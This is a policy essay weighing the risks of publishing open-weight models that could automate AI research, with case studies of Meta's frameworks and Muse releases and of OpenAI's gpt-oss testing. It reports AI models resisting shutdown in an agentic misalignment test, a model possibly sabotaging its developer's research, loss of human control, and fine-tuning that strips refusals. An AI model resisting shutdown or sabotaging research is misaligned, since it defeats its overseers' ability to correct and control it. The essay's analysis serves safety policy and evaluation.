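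Lambert (2026) argues in *6 months to live for open models* that no country can stop the spread of open models alone, writing that "there is no stopping the open-source ecosystem". If only the United States banned a model, he argues, attackers could still get it elsewhere and only law-abiding users would lose it. He thinks a global agreement could set a ceiling on open models, although governments are not close to one.

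Neither of these essays quite asserts that nothing important happens in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help by giving defenders more time. Zuckerberg's essay for Meta is less consistent with that premise, because he writes that competitors copy innovations within months but calls a two-month advantage incredibly valuable in the same passage. If two months are worth that much to a company, they may also matter to the people who have to prepare for what it has built.

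### A short delay reduces benefits as well as harms

If comparable weights are six months away, withholding a model prevents at most six months of misuse. It also costs universities and small companies at most six months of good use. As a rough formula:

net gain from withholding = months of delay × (harm avoided per month − benefit lost per month)

The difference in brackets determines which choice is better, while the length of the delay affects how much is at stake. Someone who accepts the diffusion argument should therefore be nearly indifferent about release, unless there is another reason to favour it. The formula leaves out effects that outlast the delay, such as discoveries that recipients make with the model and keep.

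One can defend open release without the diffusion argument. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) does so for frontier models, denying that open alternatives are inevitable. Frontier models are so expensive that only a few firms may be able to build them, and fewer still may be willing to share them without a direct financial return. This scarcity is a better reason to publish than diffusion is, because a release does the most good when nobody else would have made it. But it also means the developer can't excuse any harm by saying that someone else would soon have caused it.

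How much one developer's restraint matters depends on how far it is ahead of the next. Suppose the leading developer could publish an automated researcher today, a second developer could do so in six months and a third in seven. If the leader holds back, the public gets the capability six months later. If the second developer also holds back, that adds only one month. The claim that restraint achieves little is therefore plausible when several developers are close together, but not when one has a clear lead. If the leader publishes today because it expects a rival to publish in six months, the capability spreads six months earlier than it otherwise would have.

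### How much can happen in six months

The premise that little happens in the meantime is weakest for research automation, because ability improves more in the same number of months when AI speeds up AI research.

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the time horizon of frontier models has doubled every four to seven months. Suppose that it doubles every six months at the normal pace, that open models are six months behind, and that the best open model can do eight-hour tasks.

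| Pace of research at the leading developer | Normal progress covered in six months | Best open model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Twice normal | 12 months | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| Three times normal | 18 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |

At the normal pace, the closed model can handle tasks twice as long as the open model can. At three times that pace, it can handle tasks eight times as long, so it can do eight-day tasks when the open model can do one-day tasks, counting in working days. This ratio is sensitive to the doubling time. If task length doubles every seven months at the normal pace, tripling the pace raises the ratio from about 1.8 to 6, and if it doubles every four months, the ratio rises from about 2.8 to 23.

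The example assumes that open models stay six months behind. If their developers also worked at three times the normal pace, they would make up six months of normal progress in two months, and the closed model would still be only one doubling ahead. But some of the delay is hard to shorten. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovations would need perhaps three months for a new training run. At triple pace, the leader would make nine months of normal progress in that time. Epoch AI also expects the capability gap to widen as leading companies use more of the best AI for their own research, though in April it thought the effect was still small.

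Suppose the leader publishes its automated researcher, and a follower with enough chips uses it to triple its pace. In six months the follower makes 18 months of normal progress. If it had instead worked at its normal pace while waiting six months for a comparable open model, it would have made only six months of progress. The early release puts it 12 months of normal progress ahead of where it would have been. It keeps that advantage afterwards, assuming it works at triple pace from then on either way. The difference would be smaller if the follower could already get some of the speed-up through paid access.

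The acceleration could be much larger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research. Progress would accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, were above 1. It would fade if r were below 1, because new ideas would become harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. A six-month lag would then amount to five years of progress at today's pace.

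Those are large assumptions. The estimates of r come from limited data, and Chan and colleagues describe possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation and training runs that take months. They also say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start such a process. But the diffusion argument could fail with much less than a tenfold acceleration. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt guesses that open release will probably become harmful once models make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast.

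Greenblatt is nonetheless unsure that campaigning against such releases would be useful, partly because he thinks large companies and governments probably won't want to publish models that capable. If he is right, comparable open weights may not follow as quickly as they did in the past, when someone was both able and willing to publish them.

Research automation also undermines a more relaxed view of open weights. Astral Codex Ten argues that if closed models were about six months ahead, aligned AI systems would have time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. A footnote contrasts today's situation, in which people can use an open model "but not improve upon it", with a scarier world in which anyone who held the weights could be a frontier laboratory. With an automated researcher, anyone with enough chips would be much better able to improve an open model.

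Acceleration doesn't always favour withholding, because the wider gap in the example is also a wider gap in power between the leader and everyone else, which advocates of wide sharing fear. A temporary lead benefits the public only if the leader uses some of it for safety or defence. If the leader uses all six months to extend its lead, the release comes later and the company becomes more powerful.

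### Harmless, no worse, or unavoidable

People who say that a release doesn't matter may mean that it does no harm, that it does no additional harm, or that nobody can prevent the capability from spreading. These claims have different consequences for a frontier developer, whose model has no public equivalent, than for a developer behind the frontier.

| Claim | Developer at the frontier | Developer behind the frontier |
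|---|---|---|
| Release does no harm | Can publish at any time | Can publish at any time |
| Release does no additional harm | Can't yet say this, because nothing comparable is public | Can publish if its model really adds nothing |
| Nobody can prevent the spread | Can still affect the date and use the delay | Has little effect on the date, but can still help people prepare |

In his essay for Meta, Zuckerberg comes close to claiming that release does no harm when he extends his argument about superintelligent lawyers to computer security. He argues that if everyone had a superintelligent security expert, computers would become more secure than they are today. If that were true, a developer could publish such a model whether or not other developers had the same capability or would ever publish theirs.

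OpenAI claimed that releasing gpt-oss would cause no significant additional harm, and supported this by testing models people could already download. A developer can't make the same claim by pointing to an open model it expects next year, or to a rival's closed model, since the rival still controls access to it. Equal test scores may not be enough either. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* warns that a model's architecture or outputs can reveal advances in training methods. A release could therefore help rivals that already had an equally strong model.

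A person can believe that nobody can prevent the spread and still think it will do great harm. Casper calls powerful open-weight models inevitable in the full title of the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, but spends most of the talk on ways to make them safer. A frontier developer that publishes because the spread is inevitable is only predicting that someone else would do the same harm later, which does not show that its own release is harmless.

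### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability scarce forever, but objects that accepting this does nothing about the danger. She calls the time between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to build defences.

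*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why such a buffer exists. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. These improvements let more people build models of a given strength (the access effect), but they also let the largest spenders build stronger ones (the performance effect). Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at a few rich companies and reach everyone else later, and a company that publishes its weights gives up that delay.

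Toner would lengthen the buffer by somewhat delaying the release of new capabilities and by forecasting them earlier. Even Zuckerberg wants defenders to have a head start. His essay for Meta proposes that companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it can secure critical systems before the public gets the final versions.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) divides the possible preparations into three kinds. Avoidance makes people less likely to use an available capability dangerously. Defence blocks or limits the initial harm from such use, and remedy reduces the damage that follows. Once people have downloaded an automated researcher, cloud companies could check what large training runs are for. Organisations could test the models it helped build for hidden faults before relying on them, and could practise isolating and replacing a faulty one.

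Adaptation is less certain to keep up with automated research. Toner limits her argument to misuse and to fixed levels of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Defenders can prepare for a known attack, and a better model doesn't necessarily make those preparations useless. The value of an automated researcher depends more on how it compares with what others are using, and its main product is a stronger model whose abilities nobody has tested yet. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats and a risk of losing control of AI all arrived within a few years.

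In the worked example, people have six months to prepare whether research runs at the normal pace or three times as fast, but at triple pace they have to prepare for 18 months of normal progress. Each month of delay therefore matters more, but six months is less likely to be enough. Chan and colleagues note that defences against computer attacks might keep pace, because AI can speed up both sides. Vaccines would be slower, since people still have to manufacture and distribute them. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before an acceleration begins and to require companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, since outsiders may otherwise learn of the change only after much of the time to prepare has passed.

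## Meta's frameworks and releases from 2025 to 2026

Meta has moved between several of these views in less than two years. In early 2025 it promised to hold back any model it rated high-risk. It then grew more cautious about open weights in general and launched its new flagship as a closed model. By October 2026 it was publishing weights again. During this period it also added to its safety framework a test for research automation, designed around Meta's own ability to check new models.

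### The first framework and the turn to caution

Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, after more than a decade of releasing AI research and models openly. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. According to the change log in its successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta was originally to release models with moderate or lower risk, not release those with high risk, and stop work on those with critical risk.

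Meta's earlier framework did not include AI research among its risks, so a model able to do the work of Meta's own researchers could have qualified for release as long as it gave little help with weapons or hacking. The upper risk levels were also hard to reach, because Meta mainly considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The later framework defines this as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. A model that made an already possible attack much easier might not have met that standard.

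At the end of July 2025 Zuckerberg published a statement about what he called personal superintelligence. He cited the risks of such systems and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Nolan saw this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and he called the improvement slow but undeniable, according to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*.

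When Meta's chief executive discussed self-improving AI and the limits of open release together, the company's framework had no rule about self-improvement. Meta added one eight months later.

### A closed flagship

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, its first reasoning model and the first of a new family, inside its Meta AI assistant. Unlike Meta's Llama models, Muse Spark was closed. Fortune (2026) called it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. The rivals sold access to any developer, while Meta offered only a private preview of its API. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions.

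*Life After Llama*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, gives a commercial explanation for the change. Meta was investing in what its own products needed, such as understanding images from billions of users with cameras and answering health questions, and preparing to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. The article calls the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

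Meta also had a safety reason for withholding the weights. According to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta rated the model high-risk without safeguards because it could not rule out a serious contribution to chemical or biological attacks. The safeguards included refusals, measures to detect and deter repeated attempts at misuse, and long-term monitoring of users. Only the refusals trained into the model itself could be released with the weights.

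Both explanations fit the facts, and Meta has published nothing that shows how much weight it gave each. But the safety finding would have been a good reason to keep this model closed even if Meta had no commercial interest in doing so.

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta's second framework is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark's launch. It changed the instruction for every level of risk.

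| Level | Instruction in 2025 | Instruction in 2026 | When a model reaches this level in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy | It has relevant abilities but could not contribute substantially to a catastrophe |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Deploying it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe |
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations | Developing it could already contribute substantially, or deploying it would uniquely enable a catastrophe that Meta can't prevent by other means |

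Meta may now deploy a high-risk model after showing that mitigations, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta launched a model it rated high-risk one day after replacing a rule against releasing such models. The old rule might not have stopped the launch, because the old standard for a high rating was harder to meet.

Meta described the new framework as significantly updated and more rigorous, and said its standards applied whether a deployment was open, closed or through a controlled interface. The claim of greater rigour is fair in one respect, because a model now counts as high-risk if it would be a material factor in a catastrophe, even if it would not be the essential one. More models should therefore be classed as high-risk, but that classification alone no longer determines whether a model can be released.

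The change makes sense for a hosted model because Meta keeps control of access. Its effect on open-weight releases depends almost entirely on how strictly Meta judges its mitigations. Meta says in the framework that it will assume people who download a model can continue training it. If Meta applies that assumption strictly, a high-risk open model needs safeguards that survive hostile fine-tuning, and developers have no reliable ones. The old and new instructions would then usually lead to the same decision.

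Meta's example for biology is less strict. On BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, a model above the moderate level must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. These figures could be adequate for a hosted model with other defences, but they would mean little for a downloadable one unless Meta measured them after someone had tried to train the refusals away.

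The framework also contains a version of the argument that releasing a model's weights is equivalent to having them stolen. At the high risk level, Meta tightens access to the weights and adds protection against copying. It assigns the level before applying any mitigations, so good refusal scores do not remove the duty to guard the weights. Meta does not explicitly rule out publishing those weights, but doing so would defeat the purpose of guarding them.

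Meta sets extra tests for open releases. Before publishing weights, it must fine-tune the model in each dangerous subject to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. This is a clear improvement, since Meta skipped adversarial fine-tuning for its earlier Code World Model. When testing agents, it must supply software suited to the task and a generous budget. If Meta later publishes the weights of a model it first released as closed, it must promptly update its published safety report.

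Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either may approve a deployment after reviewing the remaining risk. Meta also considers a model's benefits, which it admits are hard to measure. This gives the company more discretion than a fixed limit on risk would.

### How the 2026 framework treats AI research

The second framework added a third risk area, loss of control, and put AI research in it. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that have a significant effect on the world, and can't feasibly regain that ability. The framework focused on two things people need to stay in control: a way to understand a system before deploying it, and a way to oversee it afterwards. It did not try to list every catastrophe that might follow from losing control.

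Automated research threatens the first of these. In Meta's scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities and behaviours appear faster than an organisation can evaluate them. For example, if testing a new model properly takes ten weeks, a company that produces one every six months has time to finish, but if automated researchers produce one every month, the company must either deploy models it doesn't understand or let untested ones pile up while its researchers are already using them.

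Meta tests for this danger in two stages. It first checks whether the model can, without help, consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take an experienced professional two hours or more. If the model passes neither this check nor the others for loss of control, Meta rates its risk in this area as moderate or lower. If it passes any of them, Meta runs harder tests.

Meta's harder test for research automation is whether the model can complete tasks representative of a senior research engineer's work improving AI at Meta. Meta also counts a result that makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The engineering test seems to fall between OpenAI's two levels, since a senior engineer's work is more demanding than a mid-career assistant's, but a model could pass it without being able to run a whole research programme.

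The two-hour checkpoint is useful mainly as an early warning. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, models would progress from two-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 8 to 14 months, and Meta would have that time to improve its testing. This estimate is rough because the doubling times are based on a 50% success rate, while Meta asks for consistent success.

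Meta would recognise faster progress in general, in one way, by its models reaching the top of new public benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' publication. This would have to happen in several important fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, with at least two recent benchmarks in each field over an 18-month period.

This is more concrete than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's description of acceleration, and outsiders could check much of it. But it measures how long benchmarks last, which depends partly on how hard they were to begin with. A company catching up with its rivals could also exhaust new benchmarks quickly for reasons unrelated to automated research, such as buying more chips. Eighteen months is also a long time to wait for confirmation if progress is speeding up, though the engineering test should give an earlier signal.

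If Meta concludes from the harder tests that a model could contribute substantially to such a scenario, the model is at least high-risk. Meta then does more analysis to decide between high and critical, including preparing a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to use. As precautions, Meta plans to detect dangerous behaviour, prepare safety cases in advance, keep models easy to monitor, and track how far autonomous research changes the pace of AI progress.

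Meta also promises to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from its internal use of AI and, where appropriate, to give authorities a summary. If it notices relevant abilities rising at an unprecedented rate, it will update the authorities sooner. These reports would help outsiders prepare, though they would depend on Meta to notice the rise and decide what to tell them.

### Whose control the test protects

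All these precautions help an organisation that uses an automated researcher keep control of its own work, but they don't limit what anyone else could do with one. Suppose Meta builds a model that passes the senior engineer test, then expands its testing team to keep up with faster development. Meta would then have dealt with the danger in its scenario and could rate the remaining risk as moderate or lower. The framework would have no specific rule against publishing the model, apart from the duty to guard a high-risk model's weights, even if other companies could use it to develop models faster than they could test them.

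Meta does not treat open weights as a special case for loss of control because it says this risk "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment", including use inside the company. By contrast, it expects catastrophes from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons to come mostly from people who misuse a model, whether closed or open.

This is partly true. As Anthropic recognised in 2025, a model can sabotage its developer's research even if no one outside the company has the weights. A framework that applied only to releases would miss what may be the earliest risk.

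But the probability may be similar for each organisation without being similar for the world. Say that a company using an automated researcher has a 2% chance of losing the ability to test its own models. If only the developer has the researcher, the total risk is 2%. If ten well-equipped companies have it and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control is about 18%:

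1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The real figure could be higher, since some recipients would test less carefully than Meta, or lower, since few organisations have the computing power to develop models faster than they can evaluate them. The number and quality of the recipients matter, and an open release gives the developer less influence over both than any other type of deployment.

The definition of critical risk could also stop such a release. A model counts as critical if deploying it would introduce new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta can't adequately estimate, and if Meta can't mitigate them in the planned deployment. Someone who took the danger of publishing an automated researcher seriously could argue that it meets this definition, but Meta does not say so itself, so the result would depend on who made the decision.

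### What the first Muse reports found

Meta did not have to make that decision for Muse Spark. In April, it concluded that the model's abilities in programming, machine learning and complete research projects were "too constrained" for the sustained, creative work that could speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it. Meta rated the risk of losing control as moderate or lower.

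The report's scorecard includes two tests close to AI research. MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions. AIRS-Bench is a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 0 matches the worst working solution and 100 matches the best human result so far.

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 15.8 | 18.6 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| AIRS-Bench | 64.8 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.5 |

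Muse Spark came last on both MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench. Its large gap behind Claude and Gemini on MLE-bench is partly doubtful, because Meta found that those models sometimes seemed to remember winning solutions. Its smaller gaps on AIRS-Bench, and behind GPT-5.4 on MLE-bench, may reflect the difference better. These results support Meta's conclusion that Muse Spark was behind the leading closed models at research in April. The comparisons were with closed models, so they don't show how much Muse Spark would have added to what open models could do.

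For chemical and biological threats, Meta did compare Muse Spark with three unnamed open models, using tasks chosen to represent the main obstacles an attacker would face. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on biological threats, while the best open model scored 56.3. It scored 66.7 against 53.3 on chemical threats, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Under the frontier criterion, chemistry would therefore have been a stronger objection to publishing the weights than biology. Muse Spark was high-risk before mitigations under Meta's own framework in any case.

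In a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as resisting being shut down, Muse Spark scored 47.7% (lower is better), while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 0%. In its framework, Meta gives 50% as an example of the highest score it would accept from a model that has passed an early checkpoint for loss of control. A model that only narrowly met such a limit would be a poor candidate for research at organisations that don't monitor it.

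In July, Meta (2026) released Muse Spark 1.1 after concluding that it could not rule out high cybersecurity risk either if it offered the model without mitigations. Its chemical and biological finding had not changed, and it still rated loss of control risk as moderate or lower. Meta was therefore recognising more dangers in its own models while it moved back towards open weights, but research automation was not yet one of them.

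### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta announced that it would again focus on open-weight models. It published a small one, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Because Muse Glimmer was weaker than Meta's flagship, it posed less of a problem for the company's framework.

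In *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg explained the return as a way to spread power, while critics emphasised Meta's business interests. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the announcement as the latest attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy and to stand apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models. Platformer observed that the essay's policy proposals closely matched Meta's commercial interests. Faster approval of data centres could help Meta rent out computing power, and export controls on chips would hold back the Chinese companies whose open models compete with its own.

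These motives make Meta's commitment to open weights less dependable, though they don't refute the argument about power. Meta opened its models under Llama, closed them when it wanted to compete for business customers, and opened some again when it needed to stand out, so it could change its mind again. Developers who build on one of its open models can't count on the next one being open.

Meta published the Muse Spark 1.2 weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, about nine weeks after promising them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers. Several companies offered it as a hosted service from the first day. The licence includes limited commercial terms, which Meta said would let many developers use the model for free.

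In April, Meta judged Muse Spark too limited for long, creative research work. In October, it wrote that Muse Spark Open "excels at long-horizon tasks, complex software engineering, and multi-step reasoning". Most of AI research depends on these abilities, so the April result is a poor guide to what Muse Spark Open can do. However, Meta's statement is advertising, which is weaker evidence than a test, and a model can be good at long programming jobs without being able to choose worthwhile experiments.

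Recipients can also improve the model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for fine-tuning the model on examples and training it with reinforcement learning. A company could use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing its own laboratory's research tasks. Such uses are legitimate and much of the reason for releasing weights, but they mean a test of the original model gives only a lower limit on how capable a skilled recipient could make it.

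### The safety basis for Muse Spark Open

Meta said it considered the release safe because it had given the model additional safety training to address problems specific to open weights, and because the model had met the release thresholds in what Meta now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta said the results showed strong safeguards in the risk categories it had measured. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon", but it is unclear whether that report has appeared.

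The open release of Muse Spark 1.2 is hardest to reconcile with Meta's earlier findings on chemistry and biology. In July, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 would pose a high risk without safeguards. It reached the same conclusion about Muse Wonder, a stronger model it launched three days before the open release, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. Muse Spark 1.2 came between these two models. It would be surprising if its unprotected weights were clearly safer than those of Muse Spark 1.1, unless Meta had removed dangerous knowledge or the tests had changed.

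Muse Spark Open could have met the thresholds in a few ways. Meta may have fine-tuned it adversarially and found that the result stayed below high risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That would be fairly good evidence for releasing the weights. Meta may instead have decided that the extra safety training was robust enough, which would be much weaker evidence because others have easily removed such training. Or the newer framework may set different conditions. Meta did not explain in its announcement which of these it relied on.

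The announcement does not mention research automation. Meta wrote only that its evaluation covered "the most severe risks". The Muse Wonder card, published the same week, covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, the same three areas as the April framework. The newer framework therefore probably kept the old structure, which would leave research automation as a question about Meta's own control. Meta did not mention a rule about recipients when it announced this release, though whether the newer framework added one would matter most for future releases.

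Muse Spark Open probably didn't test such a rule, because Muse Spark 1.1, released only three months earlier, had stayed at moderate or lower for loss of control. Releasing Muse Spark Open showed that Meta is willing to publish a strong coding model whose close relatives raised concerns about weapons, but not what the company would do with a model that could replace its senior research engineers.

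### The models Meta kept closed

By the time Meta published Muse Spark Open, it had two newer generations that it had not opened.

| Model | First offered | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open from the start |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By August 2026 | Open since 15 October |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Closed at launch, with no decision announced |
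| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | Closed at launch, with no decision announced |

Meta would not say whether it planned to open Muse Spark 1.3, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not cover frontier models. It therefore gives Meta little reason to publish its strongest models in Europe. Meta was equally noncommittal about opening Muse Wonder, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

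The difference between the open and closed models may matter more for research than their benchmark scores suggest. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compared Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full on the kinds of task Meta had trained them for and on unfamiliar ones. When the two models scored the same on familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones. Meta attributed this to a larger and stronger base model, the version that exists before training on particular tasks. Research regularly involves problems that nobody prepared the model for, so the larger model is probably the better researcher.

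Willison thought the Muse Wonder models might be Meta's first in the same class as Anthropic's Fable. If so, Meta has been openly releasing an older model after a delay while keeping its best one for its own products and paying customers. This is a reasonable way to limit the danger of an open release, but it is harder to reconcile with Meta's explanation for publishing Muse Spark Open, that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", or with Zuckerberg's case against companies that keep their strongest models to themselves.

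Delaying a release also does little for safety unless Meta uses the time to learn something, such as how much the hosted model speeds up customers' research. Meta has not made its releases conditional on such a measurement. Its releases would follow much the same order if it opened each model's weights once it had something better to sell.

### Safety reports that follow the release

Meta's record can usefully be compared with its own scenario in which development outruns evaluation. Between April and mid-October 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark and four stronger successors. It published the full safety report on Muse Spark 20 days after launch. It released Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open with model cards and promised a fuller report on each.

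A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late, since Meta may have finished the important tests before each launch and needed more time to write them up. Meta also announced in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that it would release the model's most intensive reasoning setting only after additional safety tests. Developers should wait in this way when they haven't finished checking a new ability.

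Meta could withhold that setting because it was running the model on its own servers. It cannot do this with Muse Spark Open, which others are already adapting. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for example, is a copy converted for use with local software. For an open release, outsiders need the full evaluation before the weights are public, because Meta cannot act on mistakes they find in it afterward.

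## Can tests before release rule out research automation?

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it published test results with the weights. Three of the tests covered self-improvement (research automation), which OpenAI tested less thoroughly than biology or hacking. Testing it less was defensible for gpt-oss, but the reasons for doing so are much weaker for the models developers might release now.

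### The three self-improvement tests

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with two of its own closed reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

| Test | Task | Result for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in a public software project | 62.4%, against 69.1% for o3 and 68.1% for o4-mini |
| OpenAI PRs | Make a change that an OpenAI employee had made to the company's code | Two percentage points below o4-mini |
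| PaperBench | Reproduce a published AI paper from scratch | Below both o3 and o4-mini |

SWE-bench Verified tests general programming, which requires no knowledge of AI. The second test is closer to a research engineer's daily work. The model received OpenAI's code from before the employee's change and a written description of what to do. It passed if its version satisfied tests that it couldn't see.

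PaperBench is the broadest of the three. The model had to understand a paper from a leading 2024 conference, write the code and run the experiments. A marking scheme divides each reproduction into hundreds of small steps, so partial success earns credit. OpenAI used ten of the benchmark's 20 papers and did not let the model browse the web.

In all three tests, someone else has decided what to build and how to tell whether it works, so none measures the ability to choose a research idea.

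OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below the High level of self-improvement, which is equivalent to giving each researcher a mid-career engineering assistant. The argument seems to depend on a comparison with OpenAI's best closed models, which the company considered well below High. The gpt-oss model did no better than them on any of the three tests.

That is a reasonable inference about the model as OpenAI released it. But the gaps between gpt-oss and o3 were small, and retraining might close them. Anyone could retrain gpt-oss, whereas o3 stayed on OpenAI's servers.

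### Adversarial fine-tuning

For biology and hacking, OpenAI did consider what others could turn the model into by fine-tuning it. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which reduced its refusals to almost zero without noticeably harming its general abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible in each field.

Both steps used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The biology version used a web browser to practise answering specialist questions. The hacking version used a command line to practise capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a program to find hidden text.

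Wallace and colleagues wanted to imitate a capable attacker. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

They did not do the same for self-improvement. Their one-sentence explanation was that the model was not close to High and that they thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to "substantially increase these agentic capabilities", meaning the model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. They reported no experiment to support the second claim.

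### What METR reviewed

OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to check its method before the release. According to METR's published account, it examined only the fine-tuning experiments for biology and hacking. It did not look at self-improvement, assess the model's overall abilities or consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account before METR published it. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days.

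METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. METR thought OpenAI had dealt with five of the six urgent ones, for example by adding training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The sixth urgent recommendation was to state clearly what would make a model count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore can't check how far below the threshold gpt-oss was, even in the field OpenAI studied most carefully. They can't check this for self-improvement either, where the claim that gpt-oss was "not close" is an important part of OpenAI's argument.

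METR also notes that it was not asked about recipients with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. Its example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

That may be unusual in biology, but it is normal in AI, where companies regularly adapt open models for their own products. One example is Perplexity's Deep Research, apparently built on DeepSeek's R1, which Wallace and colleagues used to estimate how much browsing could improve an open model.

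### Testing OpenAI's two reasons

OpenAI was probably right that gpt-oss was far from High. In September 2026, its much stronger closed model GPT-6 Astra still scored below the company's indicative level for High on a test of research debugging. Fine-tuning probably could not have taken gpt-oss past that level a year earlier.

The claim about incremental fine-tuning is less certain, though the hacking experiment gives it some support. Like research engineering, hacking requires a model to work at a command line, notice what went wrong and try something else. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for hacking still scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional-level challenges. No model completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, even with hints.

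gpt-oss had also already been through extensive reinforcement learning before its release, much of it on coding and mathematics. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected only targeted improvements from more of the same. And some of the gain in biology came simply from removing refusals. There would be little to gain that way in AI research, because models seldom refuse to debug a training script.

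But the hacking result is only one example, and the training tasks were exercises with short solutions, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model on hundreds of its own research projects. OpenAI was unusually well placed to find out, because its collection of past code changes came with hidden tests that could have provided the score reinforcement learning needs.

A useful experiment would have trained gpt-oss on one set of code changes and paper reproductions, then tested it on others. It would also have needed a different kind of task, such as speeding up a training run, to show whether the model had become a better researcher or had only learned OpenAI's coding habits.

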